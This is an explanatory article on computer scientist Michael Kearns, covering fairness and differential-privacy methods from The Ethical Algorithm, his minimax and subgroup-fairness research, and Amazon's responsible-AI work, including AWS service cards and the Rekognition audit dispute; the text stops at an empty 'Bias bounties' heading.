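# Michael Kearns and responsible AI science at Amazon

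## Who Michael Kearns is and what The Ethical Algorithm argues

Michael Kearns is an American computer scientist who studies the theory of machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn rules from data. He has been a professor at the University of Pennsylvania since 2002. In 2019 he and his Penn colleague Aaron Roth published *The Ethical Algorithm*, a book for general readers about building fairness and privacy into algorithms. Since June 2020 he has also worked part-time for Amazon on what the company calls responsible AI, meaning the fairness, privacy, safety and transparency of AI systems.

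Kearns earned his doctorate at Harvard in 1989 under Leslie Valiant, who had devised the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model of learning. Researchers use the model to study how much data and computing time a method needs to find, with high probability, a rule that makes few errors. Working within this model, Kearns and Valiant asked whether a method that barely beats guessing could be turned into an accurate one. It can, and that result led to boosting, a widely used family of techniques that combine many weak rules into a strong one. In an Amazon Science profile, Kearns credits the PAC model's success to the way it joined the statistical and algorithmic sides of learning.

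He spent the 1990s at AT&T Bell Labs, where he ran the AI department for his last four years. According to his Penn web page, he also worked almost continuously in quantitative trading and research from 2002 to 2020, while he was a professor. He started at Lehman Brothers, then worked at Bank of America, SAC Capital and other firms, and finally at Morgan Stanley, which he left the month he joined Amazon.

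### The method

The book starts from the observation that most documented cases of algorithmic bias involve no ill intent. In *Ethical Algorithm Design*, a short summary of the book from July 2020, Kearns and Roth trace the problem to ordinary practice. An engineer picks one objective, usually average error or profit, and a program searches a vast space of models for the one that does best on it. Nobody can be confident of much else about the chosen model. Earlier books on the subject mostly called for better laws and watchdogs. Kearns and Roth want those too, but they argue that companies can also improve the algorithms themselves now.

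In *The Ethical Algorithm*, a talk at the Carnegie Council in New York, Kearns (2019) used college admissions to show how the trouble arises. A college wants to predict from school grades and SAT scores which applicants will succeed. Its past students come from a large majority group and a small minority group. The minority students are slightly better prepared, but their SAT scores are lower because their families cannot pay for coaching and retakes. A program that looks for the single dividing line with the fewest overall mistakes will fit the majority, and in Kearns's example it rejects every qualified minority applicant.

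For example, suppose the data cover 1,000 students, 50 of them from the minority, and 25 of those 50 are qualified. Rejecting all 25 produces 25 errors. Lowering the line far enough to admit them also admits the majority students between the old line and the new one, most of whom failed. If the failures in that group outnumber the successes by more than 25, the higher line has the lower total error, and a program instructed only to minimize error will return it.

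To prevent this, the college has to begin by naming the people it wants to protect and the harm it wants to protect them from. Here that is minority applicants, and the harm is rejection when they would have succeeded. Kearns and Roth do not think one definition of fairness fits every case, and they leave this choice to people. The next job is to put the choice into mathematics. The false-rejection rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the model turns down, and the college can require that the rates for the two groups differ by no more than some amount g. That requirement then goes into training, so that the program solves a new problem:

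minimise the overall error, subject to |false-rejection rate of group 1 − false-rejection rate of group 2| ≤ g

Kearns applies the same constraint to loans. He considers it a modest change for practitioners, who already solve optimisation problems, although the constrained version is harder to compute.

When g is 100%, it rules out no models, and the program returns the original line, which rejects all the qualified minority applicants and almost none of the qualified majority. As g falls, there are fewer models to choose from, so the lowest possible error can only stay the same or rise. Training a model at each value of g and plotting its error against its unfairness produces a trade-off curve, also called a Pareto frontier. The curve runs from the most accurate model, which is also the most unfair, to a model that has no gap between the groups but makes more mistakes. Kearns showed such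 curves for three real data sets, including one on criminal reoffending and one on school performance.

The last step is choosing a point on the curve, which is where, in his words, "science has to stop and policy has to start". He told Daniel Akst, in an interview for Penn's alumni magazine, that the choice belongs to political leaders, philosophers and others with a stake in it. He added that ignoring the trade-off does not avoid it. An organisation that never draws the curve may be using a model that lies off it, which it could make both fairer and more accurate.

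In Brookings' *The Ethical Algorithm* (2020), the transcript of a public discussion in Washington, Roth says that people like him perhaps talk about trade-offs more than they should. His example is a health-care product that was supposed to find the patients most in need of help. Its makers lacked data on health outcomes, so they predicted future medical costs instead. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick white patients, and the product underrated their need. Predicting health outcomes would have made the model both fairer and more accurate. Kearns replied that someone would still have to pay to collect the outcome data. Both points hold. The trade-off curve describes what is possible with one data set and one family of models, and better data can move the whole curve.

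### Outputs instead of inputs

American law on consumer lending forbids lenders to use race as an input to a model. Kearns and Roth think this is the wrong place to intervene, partly because it does not keep race out. In the United States, a ZIP code is a fairly good indicator of race, and the car someone drives or the computer they use adds more information. A model with enough such data can treat racial groups differently even if race is not one of its inputs.

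The ban can also cause harm. In the admissions example, a separate line for each group would be more accurate for both and would stop the mass rejection of qualified minority applicants. This is called a Pareto improvement in the slides that the Carnegie Council (2019) published with the talk. But a model with two lines has to know which group an applicant belongs to. If the ban prevents that and the college seeks only the lowest error, it ends up with the single line that fits the majority. This harm occurs only when the same score means different things in the two groups. When it means the same thing, one line can serve both, though the ban still does not guarantee any particular outcome.

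Kearns's alternative is to let developers use whatever data they like but require that the model's results not discriminate by race. His audience noticed that checking this requires knowing people's race, which people may prefer not to reveal. Kearns accepted the point. He said that each added demand brings more trade-offs, and that a designer who asks for everything at once may be left with nothing useful.

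A rule about outputs is at least easy to audit. In their January 2020 Brookings policy paper, *Ethical algorithm design should guide technology regulation*, Kearns and Roth point out that an auditor can compare a model's error rates across two groups without seeing its code, by feeding it cases, recording the answers and computing a few averages. They proposed giving regulators this kind of access to large technology companies for continuous audits, instead of fining companies after journalists have found the damage.

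Kearns and Roth expected companies to object that access would expose trade secrets. They answered that only regulators would have access, and that financial regulators already see the detailed trades of hedge funds under similar restrictions. They conceded that the agencies had few people able to do the work, and that an audit may find a bias that no single algorithm caused. For example, women see fewer advertisements for technical jobs partly because advertisers pay more for women's clicks. Roth also said at the Brookings event that many lenders have the data to check for gender bias but avoid looking, because a lawsuit could bring the findings to light.

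### Differential privacy

The book also criticises a popular definition of privacy and replaces it with a precise one. The popular definition is anonymisation, which means deleting names and blurring details such as age. It fails because someone can match the remaining details against other data sets. In the mid-1990s Latanya Sweeney matched "anonymous" Massachusetts medical records against the public voter roll, identified the record of the state's governor, William Weld, and mailed it to his office.

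One might demand instead that no harm ever come to a person from an analysis that includes their data. Kearns shows that this asks too much. Imagine a smoker who joins a medical study in 1950. The study links smoking to lung cancer, and the smoker's insurer raises the premium. That is a real harm, but the study would have reached the same conclusion without this one smoker. Differential privacy, which a group of computer scientists introduced in 2006, therefore compares two worlds, one in which the analysis includes your record and one in which it does not, and requires the results to look nearly the same in both. Formally, a randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and every set S of possible outputs,

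Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) makes the two worlds more alike. The smoker is protected from anything that depended on their own record, but not from what the study found about smokers in general.

In Amazon Science's *Amazon Scholars Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth discuss the ethics*, a joint interview given about a year after the book came out, Kearns illustrates the idea with a supermarket. Suppose he wants to publish each day how many people were in his local store at 1 p.m. The true count might be a couple of hundred, and he adds a random number between −25 and 25 before publishing it. The published figure still shows roughly how busy the store was, but the noise hides the effect of adding or removing any one shopper.

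That conveys the intuition but falls slightly short of the definition. Suppose the noise is a whole number from −25 to 25, with all 51 values equally likely. If 200 other people were in the store and you were not, the published figure lies between 175 and 225. If you were there too, it lies between 176 and 226. Someone who knows about the other 200 shoppers can be certain that you were there if the figure is 226, and that you were not if it is 175. Whether or not you were there, the figure has a 1 in 51 chance of revealing it, which for a daily figure comes to about seven days a year. No value of ε satisfies the inequality, because each of those two figures has probability 1/51 in one case and zero in the other.

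The standard fix is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and has infinite tails, so every output is possible with or without any one person's data. With scale 1/ε, the probability density of noise x is (ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|). One person changes the count by at most 1, and shifting this curve sideways by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

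If ε = 0.1, the scale is 10, so the published count is off by 10 people on average. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, any figure the store could publish is at most about 10.5% more likely in one world than in the other. An observer who began with even odds on whether you were there can end up at most 52.5% sure. Kearns and Roth describe the guarantee as plausible deniability, which fits these numbers. The repair doesn't reduce typical accuracy either, since the standard deviation of the noise is 14.1, compared with 14.7 for the uniform version. But the error no longer has a hard limit, and on about 8% of days it will exceed 25.

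Epsilon is an adjustable setting, like g. At ε = 1, the count is off by about one person on average, but an output can be 2.7 times as likely in one world as in the other. At ε = 0.01, the average error is 100 people in a store of 200. Repeated releases also weaken the privacy guarantee because the factors multiply. For someone who shops there every day, ten daily counts at ε = 0.1 give the same overall guarantee as one release at ε = 1. The mathematics doesn't determine the right value of ε. Kearns would accept little noise for statistics on phone apps and want much more for medical records.

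### Why fairness lags behind

When the book appeared, Kearns and Roth regarded privacy as the most mature part of the field because most specialists had settled on a definition, differential privacy, and engineers had begun to use it. Apple and Google had large deployments, and the US Census Bureau adopted it for the 2020 census. Census officials, who had a legal duty to protect respondents, then argued with researchers who wanted detailed figures about how much accuracy to give up for privacy.

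Fairness has no agreed definition, and several reasonable ones conflict. Suppose that 60% of one group of applicants to a college and 40% of another are qualified. A perfect model admits exactly the qualified people, so its false-rejection rate is zero for both groups, but it admits the two groups at different rates. To equalise those rates, the college would have to reject qualified applicants from the first group or admit unqualified ones from the second. Closing a gap between racial groups can also widen one between men and women. People also disagree about what counts as fair. In a small Penn experiment, researchers showed people pairs of criminal records and asked whether the two defendants should receive similar risk scores. Some people had much stricter standards of equal treatment than others, and a model that met those standards would be a good deal less accurate.

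The two men had only a rough sense of how far this left fairness behind, and during 2020 they variously put the gap at about ten, fifteen and twenty years. They ranked explainability even lower. Kearns said at Brookings that it lacked even one good technical definition, because a model that makes sense to a data scientist may not make sense to anyone else.

### Joining Amazon

Roth also became an Amazon Scholar in 2020. Amazon Science's *Amazon Scholars* page describes part-time posts and sabbaticals for academics who keep their university positions. Scholars may advise business leaders on strategy, work on a specific technical problem or guide junior researchers. Kearns and Roth joined the AI and machine-learning group at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells cloud computing and AI services to other organisations.

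Both gave their reasons for joining in the joint interview, published on Amazon's own site. Roth had spent most of his career asking what privacy and fairness guarantees are possible in principle. He said that AWS had real products and real concerns about them, and he hoped both to influence those products and to come back with better theory. Kearns already had years of practice outside the university, but his finance work had drawn on his general knowledge of machine learning, not on his research into fairness and privacy, which he could apply at Amazon. He also called himself a long-term fan of the company, and he had known people there for years. In Amazon Science's *Responsible AI in the wild* (2023), the two recall that they arrived expecting to apply the definitions and algorithms they already had, but that was only part of the job.

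## Making a prediction model fair

The methods that Kearns and Roth brought to Amazon suit a model with one narrow task. In *Responsible AI in the generative era*, an essay for Amazon's science site, Kearns gives the example of a lender that wants to predict which applicants will repay. The lender has records of past loans, which include each borrower's work history, income, savings, credit score and education, and whether the borrower repaid.

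The lender follows the same steps as the college. The groups are men and women, and the harm is refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it. Kearns suggests requiring the two groups' false-rejection rates to be within 1 percentage point of each other. The lender trains the model under that limit, and an auditor then estimates both rates to check the result. A lender more worried about approving people who then default, which hurts the borrower as well as the bank, would compare a different rate.

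A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If its loan officers used to turn away creditworthy women, those women are missing from its records of repaid loans, and from any training or audit that uses those records.

An audit also needs data on many people. Suppose the actual false-rejection rate is 10% for both sexes. With a sample of 1,000 creditworthy men and 1,000 creditworthy women, the estimated gap between their rates has a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 points, which is too wide to test a 1-point rule. Reducing the margin to 1 point takes about 7,000 of each.

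### Equal errors or the lowest worst error

The 1-point rule limits the gap between the groups' error rates but not the rates themselves, so a model can satisfy it by making more mistakes about the group that had the lower rate. Suppose a lender can choose among three models, and group A makes up 80% of its applicants.

| Model | Error for group A | Error for group B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
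| First | 8% | 30% | 12.4% |
| Second | 15% | 22% | 16.4% |
| Third | 24% | 24% | 24.0% |

A program that minimises overall error picks the first model. A rule that demands exactly equal errors picks the third, which is worse than the second for both groups. Minimax fairness picks the second, because its worst-off group has the lowest error. In symbols, it chooses the model h that solves

minimise over h: max over groups k of error_k(h)

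Natalia Martinez, Martin Bertran and Guillermo Sapiro had proposed this standard for yes-or-no predictions. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020), which Kearns and Roth co-wrote, supplied training algorithms with proofs that they work. The paper also points out that no group can have a lower error rate under equal errors than under minimax. If every group has the same error rate, that rate is also the worst group's rate, and the minimax model's worst rate is by definition no higher. One can therefore build an equal-error model by starting with the second model and deliberately adding errors for group A until its error rate reaches 22%.

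Equal error rates are easier to justify when people compete for a fixed number of places, because wrongly rejecting one applicant then helps another. Diana and colleagues have other settings in mind, such as predicting which children are at risk of abuse. Most of the families involved are disadvantaged, and making more mistakes about some of them doesn't help the others. Ordinary lending seems closer to these settings, because a bank can usually approve one more good applicant without refusing another. Yet an auditor who applied a 1-point rule to the error rates in the table would pass only the third model.

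Minimax has to be modified for false rejections, because a lender can bring every group's false-rejection rate to zero by approving everyone, which makes the minimax solution useless. Diana and colleagues set a cap on each group's rate and minimise overall error under that cap. They tested this on COMPAS, a set of records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the corresponding harm is wrongly predicting that someone will reoffend. The most accurate model made this mistake for about 37% of the non-reoffenders in its worst-off group. A cap of 5% raised the overall error to 39%, and a cap of zero raised it to 44%. People have to choose the cap, as they do the gap g in the college example.

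### Training as a repeated game

To find the minimax model, the computer runs a game between two programs, a learner and a regulator. The regulator gives each group a weight, at first equal to its share of the population. In each round, the learner trains a model that minimises the weighted sum of the groups' errors. The regulator then multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × error), where η sets the step size, so the weight of the group with the highest error grows by the largest factor before the next round.

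With the three models in the table, the weights start at 80% for A and 20% for B, and the learner picks the first model. That model's error is 8% on A and 30% on B, so B's share of the weight rises. The second model becomes the better choice once B has more than 7/15 of the weight, or about 47%. With η fixed at 1, the learner picks the second model from the seventh round on. It never picks the third, which has a higher weighted error than the second whatever the weights.

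The algorithm outputs the whole collection of models, and the user draws one at random for each prediction. After 100 rounds, the collection holds six copies of the first model and 94 of the second, and B's expected error is about 22.5%. More rounds bring it closer to 22%. This randomness is awkward for a lender, because two identical applicants can get different answers.

Diana and colleagues prove that, for K groups and a suitable η, ln K / (2ε²) rounds bring the worst group's error within ε of the best possible. For two groups and a tolerance of 1 percentage point, that is about 3,470 rounds, each of which trains one ordinary model. The proof assumes that the learner finds the best model in every round. It can do so in linear regression, which predicts a number. For yes-or-no predictions, no efficient method is sure to find the best model, so the learner has to approximate and the guarantee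 may fail. Diana and colleagues call the algorithm "a principled heuristic" in that setting.

The experiments used six public data sets, the smallest covering 395 Portuguese students and the largest about 50,000 internet connections. On COMPAS, which has 4,904 records, the task was to predict reoffending within two years, with groups defined by race and by sex. The researchers compared their minimax algorithm with an earlier one by Alekh Agarwal and colleagues that equalises errors across groups, using the same type of model for both. The minimax algorithm's error was about 32.5% for the worst group and about 29.5% for the best. The equal-error algorithm was less accurate for every group, with errors of 38% to 39%.

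Equalising errors did less harm on data about hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul, where the groups were the seasons. It raised the errors for autumn and winter to the level of the worst seasons, without lowering the error for any season.

The COMPAS figures come from the records used in training, so they measure how well each algorithm solved its problem, not how it would do on new defendants. The team tested performance on new data with two larger datasets, holding back a quarter of the records. The errors barely changed on the bicycle data, while the worst group's error on the internet traffic data rose from 0.22% to 0.29%. How well such results carry over to new data depends mainly on the size of the smallest group, because a rate computed from few records is unreliable.

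The algorithm needs to know people's groups during training, but the finished model doesn't need group as an input. The researchers present this as an advantage, and it matters a great deal to lenders because American law forbids them to use race as an input. In these experiments, however, they included group labels among the inputs, so the results don't show how well minimax would perform under that ban.

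### Combinations of groups

A model can approve men and women at the same rate, and black and white applicants at the same rate, and still be unfair to black women. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example in which a population is divided equally among black men, black women, white men and white women, and a model approves only the black men and white women. The model approves half of the men, women, black people and white people, so it passes every fairness test on sex or race alone. But it rejects every black woman and every white man.

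Testing all the combinations soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 of them, many with hardly anyone inside. Nor can a developer promise fairness to every possible set of people, since any model that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore protect only subgroups that a fairly simple rule about the protected attributes can describe. For approval rates, they require of each such subgroup that

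(subgroup's share of the population) × |subgroup's approval rate − overall approval rate| ≤ γ

In the example, black women are 25% of the population and their approval rate is 50 points below the average, so their score is 0.125, while women as a whole score zero. Multiplying by size stops a handful of people from dominating the test, but it gives small minorities the weakest protection. At γ = 0.01, a group that makes up half the population can be at most 2 points from the average, but a group of 2% can be 50 points away.

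To find the worst subgroup, the auditor trains a second model to predict the first model's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If it succeeds, the rule it has learned describes people whom the first model treats differently. Kearns and colleagues proved that this kind of audit is as hard as a well-known learning problem, so no fast method is likely to find the worst subgroup in every case. Ordinary learning methods often work well in practice, though. The researchers built the audit into training as another game, in which the auditor names the worst subgroup it can find and the learner retrains with a penalty for treating that subgroup unfairly.

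They tested the method on 1,994 American communities, predicting which were in the top 30% for violent crime. The auditor could define subgroups with 18 attributes, mostly the racial make-up of the residents and the police and the incomes of racial groups. They measured unfairness using false alarms, which were low-crime communities that the model labelled high-crime. The resulting models ranged from about 12% error with an unfairness score of 0.025 to about 21% error with a score of zero. Always predicting low crime would be wrong 30% of the time. A score of zero means only that this auditor found no unfairness, and a better auditor might find some.

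The problem is common in real data too. In a follow-up study, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) found that models trained to be fair on single attributes were still substantially unfair to subgroups, and that subgroup fairness could be greatly improved with little loss of accuracy. A recent survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), still recommends auditing combined groups alongside the standard tests.

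### When nobody recorded the group

All these methods require data on who belongs to which group, at least during training and auditing. Many companies choose not to ask their customers about race, and some kinds of data, such as speech, have no field for it. In Amazon Science's *Responsible AI in the wild*, Kearns and Roth describe how AWS deals with this problem in its transcription service.

AWS compares how accurately its speech recognition handles different accents. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. North American English alone has dozens of regional accents, and people who learned another language first add many more. According to Kearns and Roth, AWS records large numbers of representative speakers and carefully transcribes every word. It uses these speakers rather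 than actors, who would be easier to recruit, because actors' trained diction is unlike everyday speech. The recordings also vary in background noise and in the phone used. Some speakers report their own demographics, so AWS can also check error rates by race and gender.

AWS could instead have had software guess each speaker's race from the recording, but Kearns and Roth advise caution about this. An accent is at best weakly related to ancestry, but it directly affects how well the service works. Wrong guesses also distort the measured error rates. Suppose two groups of equal size have word error rates of 10% and 20%, and the software guesses the right group 70% of the time, regardless of how well the service transcribes the speaker. The measured rates would be 13% and 17%, so a 10-point gap would look like a 4-point gap.

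Accent is still an incomplete substitute for race. If a service does worse for black speakers than for white speakers with the same accent, comparing results by accent won't reveal the gap, so the self-reported data is essential.

Lenders often can't collect such data, and the standard practice in finance is to guess race from surname and address. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, again with Kearns and Roth, look for a better stand-in. One organisation has data that include race. It trains a proxy, which gives each person a score based on their other attributes, and hands this to a developer who lacks the race data. The score need not identify anyone's race reliably. It has to give the right error rate for the group as a whole, for every model that the developer might choose:

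(sum of scores of the people the model gets wrong) / (sum of everyone's scores) ≈ the group's true error rate

An example with two neighbourhoods of 100 people each shows how this can work. In the first, 70 people belong to the group, so everyone there gets a score of 0.7. In the second, 30 do, so everyone gets 0.3. A loan model makes 20 mistakes in the first neighbourhood and 10 in the second, with members and non-members of the group equally likely to be affected within each. The scores of the people it gets wrong add up to 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 17, and everyone's scores add up to 100. Dividing the two gives 17%, which is the group's actual error rate. The rate for everyone else is 13%. Guessing that everyone in the first neighbourhood belongs to the group and nobody in the second does would give 20% for the group and 10% for everyone else, which turns a 4-point gap into a 10-point one.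 The scores would also give the wrong error rates if the mistakes fell mostly on members of the group within each neighbourhood.

Diana and colleagues tested their proxies on census survey data from New York State, with six prediction tasks and three attributes (race, age and sex). On the task of predicting who earned more than $50,000, models trained with the race proxy had about 1 point more error than those trained with the real labels, and the gap between the groups was about 0.3 points wider. The age proxy worked almost as well as the real labels. With the sex proxy, the smallest gap the researchers could reach was about 0.7 points wider.

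On some other tasks the proxy failed and the final model broke the fairness rule. The researchers could detect every such failure while training the proxy, when someone still has the real labels. But if the population changes later, the developer may not notice.

The researchers call proxies a "second best solution", for use only when collecting the real data is impossible, and warn that someone could use the scores to discriminate. Their advice fits what AWS does with speech, where AWS can ask people directly.

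### The institution around the model

Even with perfect labels, auditing the model may not show whether its use is fair. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, and that calling a tool inside such a system fair is a category error. Some of them work on fair algorithms, and they regard most individual papers in the field as excellent on their own terms, but they criticize the habit of studying a model without the people who use it.

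Their main example is software that scores a defendant's risk of missing a court date. Its developer may guarantee that the scores treat racial groups alike. But judges decide who goes to jail, and they follow the scores only some of the time. If a judge overrides them more often for one race, the guarantee no longer holds for the judge's decisions.

The same can happen at the bank. Say the model wrongly rejects 10% of creditworthy men and 10% of creditworthy women, and a loan officer reviews the rejections. The officer reverses half of the wrongful rejections of men and none of those of women. The model passes the 1-point test, but the bank now wrongly rejects 5% of creditworthy men and 10% of creditworthy women.

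Selbst and colleagues also doubt that a formula can capture everything people mean by fairness. Firing someone because of their race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. Legality depends on how the employer reached the decision, which a comparison of error rates does not show. People also argue about what is fair and change their minds, and a definition written into code is hard to contest.

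In the joint interview with Amazon Science, Kearns said that he and Roth had tried to anticipate this criticism in their book, and that technical work is "only one piece" of a much larger pipeline. The pipeline also includes the conditions under which the data are collected and the people who use the model, and he urged researchers to talk to people at both ends. Kearns and Roth had already conceded in their summary of the book that the field tends to study machine-learning problems in isolation. They gave the example of crime prediction, where developers use arrests as a stand-in for crime. If the police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, black residents will have more arrests for the same behaviour, and a model will learn that pattern. The same problem applies to COMPAS, since a low error for every group is worth less if the recorded outcomes are biased.

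The reply accepts the criticism without fully answering it. If the model is one piece of a pipeline, an applicant may learn little about how the bank will treat them from a guarantee about that piece. Kearns wants auditors to look at outputs, and they could close part of this gap by comparing the bank's final decisions in the same way as the model's predictions. That would catch unfairness introduced by the loan officer. It would not help people whom the bank discouraged from applying, or show whether a rejected applicant had a fair chance to object.

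Making a prediction model fair would not settle whether to build it at all. For pretrial detention, Selbst and colleagues want designers to compare a risk score with policies that would make it unnecessary, such as default release for people charged with non-violent crimes. A developer who starts with a data set and an error measure has already passed over that option.

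## Disclosing and testing a cloud AI service

Unlike a lender that builds its own model, AWS often doesn't know what its speech or vision services will be used for or who will use them, because it sells the same service to many organisations that each build it into their own product. Kearns and Roth call the conditions in which a customer uses such a service "the last mile", a phrase from logistics. Their example, in Amazon Science's *Responsible AI in the wild*, is a health-care system whose doctors dictate notes on their rounds. New imaging equipment on one hospital floor makes a regular noise at a particular frequency. If AWS's training and test recordings contain nothing like it, transcription errors may rise on that floor, possibly more for some accents than for others. For example, word error rates of 8% and 10% for two accents in AWS's tests might rise to 12% and 20% there.

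AWS can test the accents, background noises and phones it anticipates, but not a room it doesn't know about. The hospital can test those conditions by recording some of its doctors on that floor, transcribing the recordings by hand and comparing the errors by accent. Kearns and Roth recommend that customers run such tests, and they also recommend extra training data to address weak spots. They expect this work to continue indefinitely because new uses keep appearing.

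The effect can be large. AWS reported in a blog post that the standard version of its transcription service, Amazon Transcribe, had a word error rate of 31.87% on a recording about video-game consoles. AWS fairly warns that one specialised recording is weak evidence of how the service performs overall, but a customer with similar recordings would care more about this figure than about the average.

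### Service cards

A customer planning its own tests needs to know what AWS has already tested. In late 2022, AWS began publishing AI Service Cards, each about an individual service. Each card has four parts, covering basic concepts, intended uses and limitations, design choices related to responsible AI, and advice on deployment. The first three cards dealt with face matching, reading identity documents and transcribing American English.

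AWS writes the cards about its own products. Vasi Philomin, an AWS vice president, and Peter Hallinan, who leads its responsible-AI work, wrote the launch announcement. They don't mention Kearns, though he explained the cards in public.

The announcement also listed six dimensions of responsible AI: fairness, explainability, privacy and security, robustness, governance, and transparency. The current list, in AWS's *Responsible AI*, adds safety (preventing harmful output and misuse) and controllability (being able to monitor and steer a system). It also expands robustness to include veracity, or correct output. The separate Amazon organisation that builds the company's large models follows the same eight dimensions. Amazon Science's *Building trust into AI* describes that group's work at length without mentioning Kearns.

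These definitions are much looser than the ones in *The Ethical Algorithm*. AWS defines fairness as "considering impacts on different groups of stakeholders". No measurement could show that a service fails that standard, so any precision has to come from the test results in the cards.

### The Transcribe card

AWS's *Amazon Transcribe* (2024) is the card for transcribing recorded American English and describes the service as of November 2023. AWS intends the service for natural speech in call centres, voicemail, meetings and broadcasts, not for synthetic voices. It warns that accuracy will vary with the use. For example, a television talk show has good microphones but several voices on one channel, while a call centre has one voice per channel but a lot of background noise.

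AWS tests the service on several data sets, and the card reports group results for one of them, which has 65 groups defined by age, ancestry, gender and regional dialect. Some are combinations, such as men under 45. Accuracy was at least 92% for every group. The measure is F1, which penalises both wrong words in the transcript and spoken words that the transcript misses:

F1 = 2 × correct words / (words spoken + words in the transcript)

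In an AWS example, a speaker says "This system can really recognize speech" and the transcript reads "This system can wreck a nice beach". Three words are correct, out of six spoken and seven transcribed, so F1 is 6/13, or 46%. Turning the spoken sentence into the transcript takes three replacements and one insertion, so the word error rate is four errors divided by six spoken words, or 67%.

An F1 of 92% doesn't determine the word error rate. For a transcript with as many words as the speech, the rate could be as low as 8%, if every error is a replaced word, or as high as 16%, if every error is a missing or extra word. AWS lists word error rate among its measures but gives no figure for it in the card.

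AWS also leaves out the name and size of the data set, which group scored worst, and the best group's score. Without that last figure, readers of the card can't tell how much accuracy differs between groups. If the best group scored 99%, its transcripts would have about an eighth as many errors as those of a group at 92%, but if it scored 93%, the groups would be nearly equal.

Kearns defended these choices in TWIML's *Service Cards and ML Governance with Michael Kearns*, a podcast episode sponsored by AWS. He said that AWS had debated whether to name the worst group and decided against it, partly because the worst group changes with the data. In speech recognition, the group with the best results on one data set can have the worst on another. He added that AWS tries to make every group's error as low as possible instead of equalising errors, since some groups are harder to serve. Beards,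 for example, hide part of the face from a face-recognition system. AWS uses many data sets and designs some to be harder than the training data, but the first cards include relatively little about any of them.

If the worst-performing group changes from one data set to another, AWS could publish results for several data sets so customers can see the variation. Trying to lower every group's error is a good reason not to promise equal error rates, but it has no bearing on whether to name the worst-performing group. Kearns also said that the usual remedy for a poor result is to collect more and better data from that group. A hospital that wanted to start its own tests with that group would first have to find out which one it is.

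The rest of the card is mostly advice to customers. AWS asks them to test the service on their own recordings and retest it when either changes. They can add specialised vocabulary, and they should apply the same rules to every demographic group. AWS recommends human review when a transcript is used in a decision about someone's rights or access to essential services.

### Cards and rankings for newer models

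AWS has extended the cards to generative models, which produce text, images or video. AWS (2024) announced cards for its first Nova models, and AWS's *Nova 2 Lite* page links to a card for that model, which was released in December 2025. On the same page, AWS publishes the summary of training data that European law requires. AIAL's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026), an evaluation by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, gave that summary a C+ for transparency and a C+ for usefulness. According to the evaluation, the summary mostly follows the official template, but it does not explicitly list large public data sets and describes other data too vaguely.

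*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found similar gaps in a broader comparison. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main model and their own practices. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, though the researchers had made several indicators stricter. Amazon lost two points and was in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

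The index scored Amazon on its Nova Premier model. According to Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, Amazon earned 3 of the 20 points for training data by stating in general terms how it acquires and processes data and why it generates synthetic data. It did not disclose how much data it used. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists Amazon among six companies that earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Amazon was also one of ten companies that disclosed nothing about energy use, carbon emissions or water use, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

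IBM also sells mainly to businesses and scored 95, so that business model doesn't explain Amazon's score. IBM lets outside parties such as auditors see its training data.

### The Rekognition audit

Outsiders can test a cloud service even if its provider discloses little, because anyone can open an account. Amazon's best-known dispute over such a test concerns Rekognition, its image-analysis service. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini reported how well several companies' services identified people's gender from photographs. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and sorted them by gender and skin tone.

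Rekognition was wrong about 8.7% of the faces overall. It made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, and its error rate was 1.3% for darker-skinned men, 7.1% for lighter-skinned women and 31.4% for darker-skinned women. An earlier audit had found similar gaps at Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. By the time of the second audit, those three had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 18 and 30 percentage points, which suggests that public criticism can lead companies to improve their systems.

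Matt Wood, a manager at AWS, objected that the audit had tested facial analysis, by having the software guess people's gender, while police use face matching, which compares one face with others. He also said that the researchers had used an outdated version of Rekognition and had ignored the 99% confidence threshold that Amazon recommended for police work. According to Wood, Amazon's own test of the newer version found no significant difference between ethnic groups in how accurately it identified gender.

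Buolamwini replied that if a company sells one biased system for analysing faces, its other face products deserve suspicion too. In an open letter that spring, dozens of AI researchers defended the audit and asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. They pointed out that no law required police to follow Amazon's advice and that Amazon had not published error rates for combinations of groups.

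Wood's distinction is sound, since a 31% error rate in guessing gender isn't a 31% rate of false matches. His point about the version is weaker, because a provider can update a cloud service at any time and so every outside audit is soon out of date. Readers also had to take Amazon's own test on trust. The audit was still good evidence that Amazon had sold a service with a very large gap in accuracy between groups.

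In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for a year. The company said it hoped Congress would use the time to write rules, but did not cite the audit. In May 2021 it extended the pause indefinitely. The pause covers face matching in criminal investigations, with an exception for finding missing people.

Kearns joined Amazon the month the pause began. In *Responsible AI in the wild*, he and Roth write only that AWS has received "critical publicity" from outside tests, without naming any of them.

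### Bias bounties

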